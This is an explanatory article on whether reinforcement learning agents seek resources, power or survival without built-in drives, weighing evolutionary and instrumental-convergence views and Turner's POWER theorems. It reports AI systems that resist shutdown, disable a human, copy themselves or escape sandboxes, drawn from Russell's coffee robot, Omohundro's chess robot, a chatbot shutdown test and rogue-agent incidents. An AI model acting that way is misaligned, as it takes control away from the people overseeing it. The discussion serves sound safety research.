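# Resource acquisition and control in reinforcement learning agents without built-in drives

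## What reinforcement learning agents are and what a built-in drive would be

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded the hiders only for staying out of the seekers' sight. The seekers used ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters. Over more than a hundred million rounds, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

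The programs in that experiment were reinforcement learning agents. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Its only feedback is a number, called the reward, that scores what has just happened; nobody shows it the right move. Researchers have trained programs this way to play board games and video games and to control robots. Some of the resulting agents seize objects, hold territory, shut rivals out or put off the end of the game, although they aren't directly rewarded for any of these things. People and other animals also do these things, and the usual explanation for their behavior starts with evolution. Because the agents have no ancestors that had to find food, researchers can use them to check whether that explanation is the only one available.

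### The learning loop

Training runs in a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of positions and speeds. It picks an action using its policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then advances one step and returns a new observation and a reward. At intervals, a learning algorithm updates the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. An episode is one run of the task from start to end.

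The reward is usually simple. In hide-and-seek, the hiders got +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, plus a penalty for straying far outside the play area. Neither side got any reward for touching a box or a ramp.

What training pushes up is the long-run total of reward, and later rewards usually count for less. The standard way to write this total is the discounted return:

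$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the next reward counts. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a point that arrives on the tenth step counts for $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The formula also implies that $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Because of the second term, an action that earns no immediate reward, such as picking up a tool, can still have a high value if it leads to large rewards later.

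### A key and an exit

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells. The leftmost cell contains a key, a locked door fills the fourth, and the fifth is the exit. The agent can step left, step right or pick up whatever is in its cell, and it can pass the door only with the key. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward, including picking up the key. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

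The shortest successful run takes seven actions: two steps left, one pick-up and four steps right. The agent earns its single point on the seventh, so the return from the start is $0.9^6$, about 0.53. Working backwards from the exit in the same way gives the best return the agent can get from each position.

| | Key's cell | Second cell | Starting cell | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | out of reach |
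| With the key | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the starting cell, the agent can expect 0.90 with the key and 0.53 without it, though it has earned nothing in either case. The extra value comes entirely from the exit and the locked door, and nobody assigned it to the key.

The agent can learn this by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate of the return for each action in each situation. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. Suppose that all the estimates start at zero, that the agent begins by wandering at random, and that each update replaces the old estimate with the new value. The estimates then stay at zero until the agent happens to go through the door with the key. That first success sets the estimate for "step right from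 the doorway" to 1. The next success sets the estimate for the step before it to 0.9, and so on back down the corridor. By the fifth success at the latest, the estimate for "pick up the key" is 0.66, higher than for any other action in that cell.

The random wandering is a weakness in a large maze, where the first success may take a very long time. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a standard test environment, is a two-dimensional version of this puzzle. According to its documentation, it is difficult for classical algorithms because rewards are rare. In the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, where a ball sits behind a locked door, the agent scores $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{steps allowed})$ for success and 0 for failure. The agent again earns nothing for the key itself.

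### Reward and what the policy pursues

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against saying that an agent like the one in the corridor wants reward and fetches the key to get it. On his account, reward makes a policy more likely to take certain actions in certain situations, and what the policy ends up steering towards has to be checked separately. In his example, a human presses a button to reward an agent for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever in the network recognises trash and carries it to the can. The agent might later work out what the button does and still have no reason to press it, because training never strengthened anything aimed at the button. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it.

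Turner restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the PPO algorithm that Baker and colleagues used. These methods adjust the policy directly and learn no explicit model of the world. The Q-learning agent in the corridor fits his argument less well, because its table contains only estimates of future reward and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Turner grants that some algorithms provably converge on the reward-maximising policy, but the proofs assume far more exploration than an agent in the real world could survive. Others think he concedes too little. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. According to a reply in the same thread, the thesis fails even for policy-gradient methods because of meta-learning, where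 training produces a policy that is itself a learner.

I don't think anyone needs to settle that dispute to study acquisition.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward function that the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimise once conditions change. This distinction works on either account. The two objectives can differ, and keys provide a good example.

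### Built-in drives, learned strategies and learned drives

People use the word "drive" for several things that have different causes. A built-in drive is a reward term or fixed behaviour, put there by a designer or by evolution, that favours resources, survival or control for their own sake. Hunger is a natural example. The corridor agent would have a built-in drive if it received $b$ points for picking up the key, even with the door unlocked and the key useless. Walking straight out would then be worth 0.9, and fetching the key first would be worth $0.53 + 0.81b$, which is higher once $b$ passes about 0.46.

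A bonus for every step on which the agent holds the key can keep it from ever leaving. At $c$ points a step, holding the key forever is worth $10c$, while leaving through the exit brings $1 + c$ and ends the episode, so the agent does better to stay whenever $c$ is above 1/9. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a related result for a model with three states. The agent can idle for a reward of 0 or pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to idling for a long time. If the designer mistakenly sets the reward of the intermediate state to $M/20$, the best policy is to stay there forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The result depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the intermediate state being easy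 to stay in, so it does not cover every bonus for a useful object.

A learned strategy is behaviour that an agent acquired in training because it raised reward, and that should stop when it no longer raises reward. A learned drive also comes from training, but it persists even when it no longer raises reward. For example, when a corridor agent with a learned strategy finds the door open, it walks straight to the exit. An agent with a learned drive still goes for the key, and receives a reward of 0.53 instead of the 0.9 it could have earned.

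All of these agents fetch the key while the door stays locked, so they cannot be told apart by their behaviour in training. To check for a built-in drive, researchers can look for a term for keys in the reward function and the code and, if there is one, remove it and train the agent again. To tell a learned strategy from a learned drive, they can leave the trained policy unchanged, make the resource useless, and see whether the agent still collects it.

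Langosco and colleagues ran a very similar experiment. Their agent moved through mazes that held keys and chests, earned reward only for opening chests, and used up one key per chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

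Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a milder case and a way to prevent it. Their agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it during training. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed them all and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it still collected some apples. Training on 100-step episodes with the same reward prevented this. Those agents had experienced stretches without monsters during training, and once the monsters were gone in testing, they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

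Training can leave a useless habit in place because the habit lowers the average return so little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise with a theorem. Suppose the habit and the intended goal diverge in a share $\alpha$ of training situations, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the habit everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at that policy. In the corridor, if the door stands open in one episode out of a thousand, always fetching the key lowers the return by 0.37 in that episode and by less than 0.0004 on average. The theorem establishes that such a policy can survive training, but not how often one does, which depends on the learning algorithm's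 biases.

Persistence is also weaker evidence than the word "drive" suggests. An agent that has never encountered an open door may keep fetching keys only because it has had no chance to learn otherwise, and further training with open doors might remove the habit quickly or slowly. Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal does not require the model to represent the goal internally or to desire it, and neither does the definition of a learned drive used here. A later TurnTrout essay adds that when a model writes out its reasoning, the text does not strictly show whether the model values reward for itself or as a means to something else.

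### The never claim and the usually claim

Acquisition here means taking or holding objects, currency, compute or space that can be useful later. Exclusion means keeping other agents from getting resources or from being able to act. The question is whether such behaviour needs biological origins. Two claims about this are easy to confuse. One is that acquisitive behaviour never appears without biological origins, and the other is that it usually appears in capable agents, whatever their task.

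One clear case is enough to refute the claim that agents without built-in drives never acquire resources. The agent must have no evolutionary past, its reward must have no term for the resource, and its behaviour must plainly secure the resource or deny it to others. The hiders that locked the ramps seem to meet these conditions. More cases like this would not establish that capable agents usually acquire resources, because that claim is about a proportion. Testing it would require knowing how many capable agents acquire little or nothing, and over what range of tasks.

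How much a counterexample proves also depends on what "acquisitive" means. If learned strategies count, the hiders that lock ramps are enough to refute the claim that agents without built-in drives are never acquisitive. A defender of that claim could reply that the hiders lock ramps only because ramps threaten them, and that biology is still necessary for a craving that persists after it stops being useful. The agent that hoarded useless keys is better evidence against this narrower claim. However, it hoarded them in mazes unlike any it had trained on, and its behavior doesn't show that it craved them.

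There are three competing explanations of the cases. On the evolutionary view, natural selection produced acquisitiveness, and a machine will lack it unless someone builds it in. On the instrumental convergence view, almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and stay in operation, whatever the goal's origin. On the task-dependent view, agents learn to acquire resources in tasks where doing so increases reward, and there is no reason to expect the behavior in other tasks.

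## The view that acquisitive drives come from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave one of the best-known statements of the evolutionary view in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He wrote that stories about machines seizing power "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that it does not supply the goal: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes human despots to the way natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species, and sees no reason to expect the same of a machine.

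Steven Pinker explicitly mentioned resources in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that Popular Science also published as *We're told to fear robots*. He argues that because natural selection is competitive, reasoning in human brains "comes bundled" with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources", but a designed system need not have those goals. As an analogy, he points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and carry off cattle.

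In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker restates the distinction in engineering terms. He describes reasoning as computation and purpose as control, which means acting to close the gap between the present state of the world and a goal state. The two are separate even in a thermostat. If an engineer gives it a better sensor and heating schedule, its target temperature will still be 20 degrees.

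In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is one adaptation among many. It helps an animal survive, but it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." They add that machines had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. Zador and LeCun point to intelligent animals that differ in how much they seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

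LeCun has kept to this position. At a conference in India in February 2026, he traced the human desire for domination to "us being social animals" and said machines will have that desire only "if we hardwire it into them" (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026).

Others defend the view by comparing AI with domestic animals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, argues that human designers decide which AI systems get to "reproduce", and that they favour friendly and obedient ones. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) makes a similar point about dogs, which breeders made smarter in some ways and tamer at the same time. The Quillette essay also suggests that people fear AI so readily because ancestors who were wary of unfamiliar minds were more likely to survive. That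 might explain the fear, but an evolved fear can still be justified.

The comparison with domestication also limits how reassuring the view is. According to an essay on the website Human Progress, AI systems are domesticated, but people should not create ones that evolve in uncontrolled competition. The philosopher Dan Hendrycks believes that the race between AI companies already amounts to natural selection, but Boudry disagrees. On either account, a machine's drives depend on the process that produced it, so a machine could develop acquisitive drives even though it is artificial.

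### Three premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence and motivation are separable, so an agent can be very good at reaching goals without having any particular goal.
2. Natural selection gave humans their motives for dominating others and amassing resources.
3. Engineered systems have only the motives that people give them.

It follows that an engineered system will not seek dominance or resources unless somebody gives it a motive to do so.

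Opponents of this view can accept that intelligence and motivation are separable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell relied on that separation in a Facebook exchange about the Zador and LeCun essay, which a forum post reproduces as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot with no survival instinct or desire for power, whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best policy for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button. Later power-seeking theorems extend the idea to much wider classes of task.

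Evolution plausibly explains why people are acquisitive, but the argument also requires that nothing else can produce acquisitiveness, which this does not show. Comparisons between animals cannot settle the question, because all animals evolved. These comparisons also concern dominance, which is different from acquisition, since an orangutan that never fights for rank still has to look for fruit.

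The conclusion therefore rests on the claim that engineered systems have only the motives people give them. Researchers can test this claim with trained agents, because they know exactly what they rewarded and can observe whether an agent pursues anything else.

The premise that machines have only the motives people give them depends on what "give" means for a trained agent. Pinker said on a 2024 podcast that a designed system "wants what we tell it to want" (The Singju Post's transcript, *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things*), but nobody tells a reinforcement learning agent what to want, because its policy comes from training. If "give" means "intend", the key-hoarding agent that Langosco and colleagues trained is a counterexample, because they never meant it to hoard keys. If "give" means "cause, knowingly or not", the premise holds, because the same researchers had made keys scarce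 in the training mazes. But in that sense people give an agent every tendency that training produces, including unwanted ones, so the premise provides no reason to expect that machines will lack acquisitiveness.

### What the view predicts

Suppose researchers place an agent in a world that contains resources but reward it for something unrelated to them. The prediction that follows from the evolutionary view depends on whether "motive" covers only the agent's final goal or also the means to it.

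On the strong version of this view, an agent without a built-in drive should show no acquisitive behaviour at all. On the weak version, such an agent may acquire whatever its task requires but has no drive to acquire more.

| The resource | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Never helps to earn reward | The agent collects no more than it would by moving at random | The agent collects no more than it would by moving at random |
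| Helps to earn reward | The agent collects no more than it would by moving at random | The agent collects what the task calls for |
| Helped during training but no longer does | The agent collects no more than it would by moving at random | The agent stops collecting, at once or after some experience |

The strong version implies that the agent in the corridor with the locked door leaves the key on the floor, never reaches the exit and earns nothing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward, so any agent that learns to solve such a puzzle is a counterexample to the strong version. The strong version is also hard to reconcile with Pinker's own definition of intelligence, because when an agent finds new means to its goal, those means will sometimes be resources.

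LeCun's replies to Russell belong to the weak version. He wrote in the 2019 debate that once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and its owner can turn it off. He added that instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else, are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives," and asked why orangutans would otherwise show no domination behaviour.

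The claim that subgoals are weaker does not hold for an agent like the one in the corridor. The locked door makes picking up the key worth 0.66. If a designer removed the exit and rewarded the agent with 0.66 for picking up the key, the action would have the same value and the agent would choose it just as readily. But if the exit is there and its door stays open, the key loses all its value as a means, and an agent that keeps learning will come to ignore it, whereas a direct reward for the key would remain. LeCun could more accurately call subgoals conditional. Orangutans are weak evidence for his view, because a solitary animal may gain little from ruling others, so someone who takes subgoals seriously could also expect orangutans to leave each other alone.

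His point about the delivered coffee is better, but it applies only to tasks that finish. Elliot Olds, another participant in the debate, gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. More money and more time in operation would always help it. Because the task has no limit, an agent with no appetite beyond it could still acquire resources without limit. The hiders in hide-and-seek were in a similar position within each episode, since they could always earn more reward by staying hidden.

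LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build an open-ended objective into a very powerful machine without safeguards, and he compared such a machine to a car without brakes. Pinker thinks that intelligence and engineering consist of balancing conflicting goals. This may be right, but it is separate from the argument about evolution because it concerns what engineers will prevent. They would have nothing to prevent if the behaviour could arise only through natural selection or deliberate design.

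Zador objected that Russell's solution is unlikely. He compared the robot that attacks people to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and offers 642 and −638, which is correct but odd. He added that a real robot would have to deal with people fighting back. Russell replied that disabling the human is the best policy in the task he had defined. The two positions are compatible. Russell needs only one task to show that a survival instinct is unnecessary, but that one example cannot settle Zador's claim, which is about how often such tasks occur.

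### Tactics in games

Agents in games have seized objects and territory, but holders of the weak version can reply that a tactic inside a game is not a drive. A chess program that captures a queen, for example, has no use for queens once the game is over. In the Popular Science extract, Pinker observes that none of the programs that had beaten people at Go and Atari games had "made a move toward taking over the lab". LeCun acknowledged in 2019 that plenty of machines could already come up with new strategies for an objective in games and simple simulations, but he denied that anyone had a good design for one that could do so in the real world.

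The reply is reasonable for hide-and-seek, where a hider that locks a ramp may be doing no more than the game rewards. But if proponents of the view apply the reply to every new case after seeing the result, no experiment could count against the view. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand what would count as a drive. One candidate is collecting that continues after the agent has had plenty of experience with the resource being useless. Another is collecting that carries over to a new task where the resource never helped.

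The key-hoarding agent does not meet the first standard because it never encountered surplus keys in training. Some of the agents that Shah and colleagues trained had encountered useless shields, and these agents stopped seeking shields once the monsters were gone, as the weak version predicts.

LeCun expects trained systems to stay within their tasks. He wrote in 2019 that nearly all AI systems learn in advance and then carry out the task without regard to the objective, so they cannot "spontaneously deviate from the original behavior." The key-hoarding agent fits this description, but the description is less reassuring than LeCun intended, because an agent that never checks its behaviour against the objective can keep a habit long after it stops serving that objective.

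The same disagreement extends to AI systems outside games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email stating that it was being shut down because the company had dropped that aim, and describing how it might copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded from the test that such systems "want to survive like we do." A defender of the evolutionary view can answer that the researchers supplied both the goal and the means. When the Quanta writer asked Hinton about a survival instinct, he gave an argument that does not depend on one. He replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive.

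LeCun also told Fortune that incidents in 2026 involving rogue AI agents came from leaky sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software. A leak can explain how an agent got out, but not why it left. If nobody hardwired a drive into the agents, someone who holds the evolutionary view has to look for the reason in the agents' tasks.

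## The view that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will try to protect themselves and acquire resources even if their goals look harmless. In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so nearly any plan that keeps it running serves its goal better than one that doesn't. Omohundro predicted that, unless its designers took great care, a powerful enough chess robot would stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He expected much the same from almost every powerful AI system, because space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal.

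The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: certain intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of his examples. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The agent places no value on its own existence, but it can count more sand tomorrow if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running.

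Bostrom agrees with much of what Pinker wrote. He warns against expecting human passions in machines, and he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction covers that show giant insects carrying off women, which wrongly assumes that an insect would find women attractive. He also holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, but he thinks that even a machine with alien goals has practical reasons to acquire resources.

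Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Neither author is predicting a built-in drive in the sense used here. Under their argument, an agent would have no reason to keep collecting a resource that stopped serving its goal.

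The argument assumes that an AI system pursues its goals consistently. Omohundro defended this assumption with a theorem from economics that an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility (a score for outcomes, weighted by their probability) or risk wasting resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would find and remove such flaws in themselves. The agent in the corridor can't rewrite itself and doesn't need to, because its training already pushes it to maximise a single number.

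Bostrom also expects an agent to be more likely to act on an instrumental reason if it is intelligent enough to recognise that reason. The corridor agent learns to pick up the key from training alone and does not need to recognise a reason for doing so.

How widely the argument applies depends on which goals the agent could have. If the reward in the corridor could be in any of the five cells, only the two placements at or beyond the locked door would give the agent a reason to pick up the key. Money and computing power are useful for many more goals, so the argument is more plausible for them. But Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's sand counter don't establish how many goals give an agent reason to acquire resources.

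### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make the claim precise enough to prove. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of the learning loop. Each consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount rate $\gamma$ and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the state has to include everything that affects what happens next. In the corridor, it includes both the agent's cell and whether the agent holds the key.

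Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states and leave the reward function open. They then examine which policies are best across many possible reward functions. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the return that the agent gets from state $s$ if it follows the best policy for reward function $R$, counting the reward for $s$ itself. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, the POWER of a state is

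$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot control that. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into a reward per step. For example, if the agent receives $r$ at every later step, the bracket equals $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction gives $r$. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a state, on average across the goals it might be given.

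Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The first door opens into room A. The second opens onto a landing, from which the agent can enter room B, C or D. Once the agent is in a room, it stays there forever and collects that room's reward at every step. The reward for each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

In room A the agent has no choices left, so the room's POWER is the average of a single draw, 0.5. On the landing the agent can pick the best of three rooms. The best of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the landing has a POWER of 0.75.

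In the hallway, the right choice for a very patient agent (with $\gamma$ close to 1) depends only on the room where it will end up. All four rooms are equally likely to be the best one, and three are behind the second door, so the second door is the right choice with probability 3/4. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ compares only the rewards one step ahead, in room A and on the landing, and each is equally likely to be higher.

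The cases in between are easy to work out. If $A$ is the reward in room A, $L$ the reward on the landing and $M$ the best reward among the other three rooms, the second door is better whenever $A < (1-\gamma)L + \gamma M$. Because $A$ is uniform, the probability of this is just the average of the right-hand side:

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

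At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.725. The pull towards the second door thus comes from looking ahead, and it grows steadily with patience.

Extra rooms help only if the agent can choose among them. If the second door dropped the agent into B, C or D at random, the expected reward behind each door would be 0.5, so the second door would lose its advantage. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to reach a related conclusion. He finds that rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, even when their desires are randomly selected.

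Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER in somewhat larger worlds in a series that begins with *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. An agent in the centre can move in four directions or stay put, and it can reach any cell within two steps, whereas an agent in a corner needs four steps to reach the opposite corner. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at every junction and least at the dead ends. A far-sighted agent has most POWER at a few cells near the middle. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner of the maze, and from the other it can reach any cell in seven. This difference hardly matters for an agent that values only the next step. Harris found the same pattern in an irregular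 world of 220 cells.

These results are about positions, which one agent can deny to another. Harris suggests that if a few central cells are the most useful to far-sighted agents, several agents might compete for them, though he says that simulations with one agent can't establish this. Later in the series, he put two agents in the same grid and found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete by default. In one case, a far-sighted agent gained from being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor. Doing so would have required it to stand at the corridor's entrance and give up some of its own freedom of movement, and keeping its own options open was worth more.

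Harris drew reward functions at random and calculated the best policy for each with value iteration, an algorithm that needs a full description of the environment and involves no learning by trial and error. Because the reward functions were random, the maps show where an agent would be well placed if its goal were still unknown. An agent with a definite goal may pass through the middle of the maze and leave. Harris makes a similar point about a hypothetical paperclip-making machine, which would first build up POWER and then use all of it to make paperclips.

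### Why most reward functions favour more options

The 3/4 in the two-door example doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. If a reward function makes room A the best, swapping A's reward with another room's makes that other room the best.

| Reward function | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | First |
| A and B swapped | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Second |
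| A and C swapped | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Second |
| A and D swapped | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Second |

Swapping rewards turns each reward function that favours the first door into three that favour the second. Different starting functions never produce any of the same three, because undoing the swap gives back the original. Reward functions that favour the second door therefore outnumber the others by at least three to one. For example, the 10 is in room A in only six of the 24 possible arrangements of the four numbers.

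Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as disfavour it. This definition lets them avoid choosing a probability distribution over all possible goals.

Their main theorem extends the swapping argument to environments where the agent may keep moving or where chance plays a part. It compares sets of long-run outcomes, each recording the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. The theorem applies if some swap of states turns the smaller of two sets into part of the larger, and if the outcomes in the two sets share no states with the other outcomes worth choosing. Then, for most reward functions, the policy with the best average reward leads to an outcome in the larger set. The original theorem establishes only a majority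 in this sense, and the three-to-one ratio comes from a later generalisation.

Shutdown is like room A, since an agent that enters it can never leave. If the agent could instead stay in any of two or more other places, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues apply this to a moment in Pac-Man when a ghost is just to the player's left. Going left ends the game, while every other direction leaves thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Under most reward functions, the best policy doesn't go left, although hardly any of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

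Russell's coffee robot example had already shown, for one task, that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct. The theorem extends this to most reward functions in such environments, because the agent can't reach most of the outcomes it could be rewarded for once it is shut down.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Extending the results to resources requires showing that a resource makes more outcomes reachable and is worth the effort of collecting. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes power away from other agents, so the theorem doesn't cover excluding others either.

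The effort of collecting a resource matters, because gaining POWER can require a detour. In one small environment from the paper, an agent can go north or north-east. If rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent is very patient, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is better for two thirds of reward functions. The northern route offers every worthwhile outcome of the other route and more, but most goals don't need the extra outcomes. The key in the corridor is a similar case when the reward could be in any of the corridor's cells. Holding the key can only help, but picking it up wastes time for three of the five possible reward placements.

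The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose reward functions that way. If someone builds an agent to go to room A, it will go to room A, however many rearrangements favour the other rooms. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't make harmful power-seeking worthwhile. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts some truth in the convergence thesis but argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Predictions should be more reliable for agents that have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

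Finally, the theorem applies to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can fully observe. Trained agents are rarely optimal. An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper gives the example of an agent with astronomically many actions. From one state, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another, so the agent soon finds both. From a second state it can reach three end states, but two of them each require one particular action that it will almost certainly never try. The second state has more POWER by the standard definition, but the first is more useful to this agent. The appendix therefore defines a version of POWER based on the best policies the agent has learned.

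### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the assumption that the agent is optimal with a property of its decision procedure that they call retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can always turn a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If there are $n$ such rearrangements, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then the settings that lead to the second set outnumber those that lead to the first by at least $n$ to one. In the two-door example, $n$ is 3.

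Very simple procedures can qualify. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. Any of five swaps turns the fatal setting into a safe one. A procedure that picks an end state at random and goes there also qualifies. Applied to the two doors, it would go through the second door three times out of four, as often as the patient optimal agent does over random reward functions. A procedure that always heads for the ghost doesn't qualify, because no setting changes what it does.

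The random procedure counts as "power-seeking" in these results even though it doesn't pursue options or calculate their value. It takes the second door more often because more rooms lie behind it, but it does have to know the way to the room it has picked. An agent that chose each step at random would open the second door only half the time.

For a harder case, Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. They consider reward functions that score the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could always reach the highest-scoring screen would leave the first room under most of these reward functions.

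A learning algorithm first has to discover that there is something outside the game's first room. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave that room under the rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so the result doesn't apply to it. They contrast it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and finds a sword. If the key earns more reward than the sword, this algorithm can produce an agent that stays in the first room with the key. If the designer swaps the two rewards, it produces an agent that leaves to get the sword.

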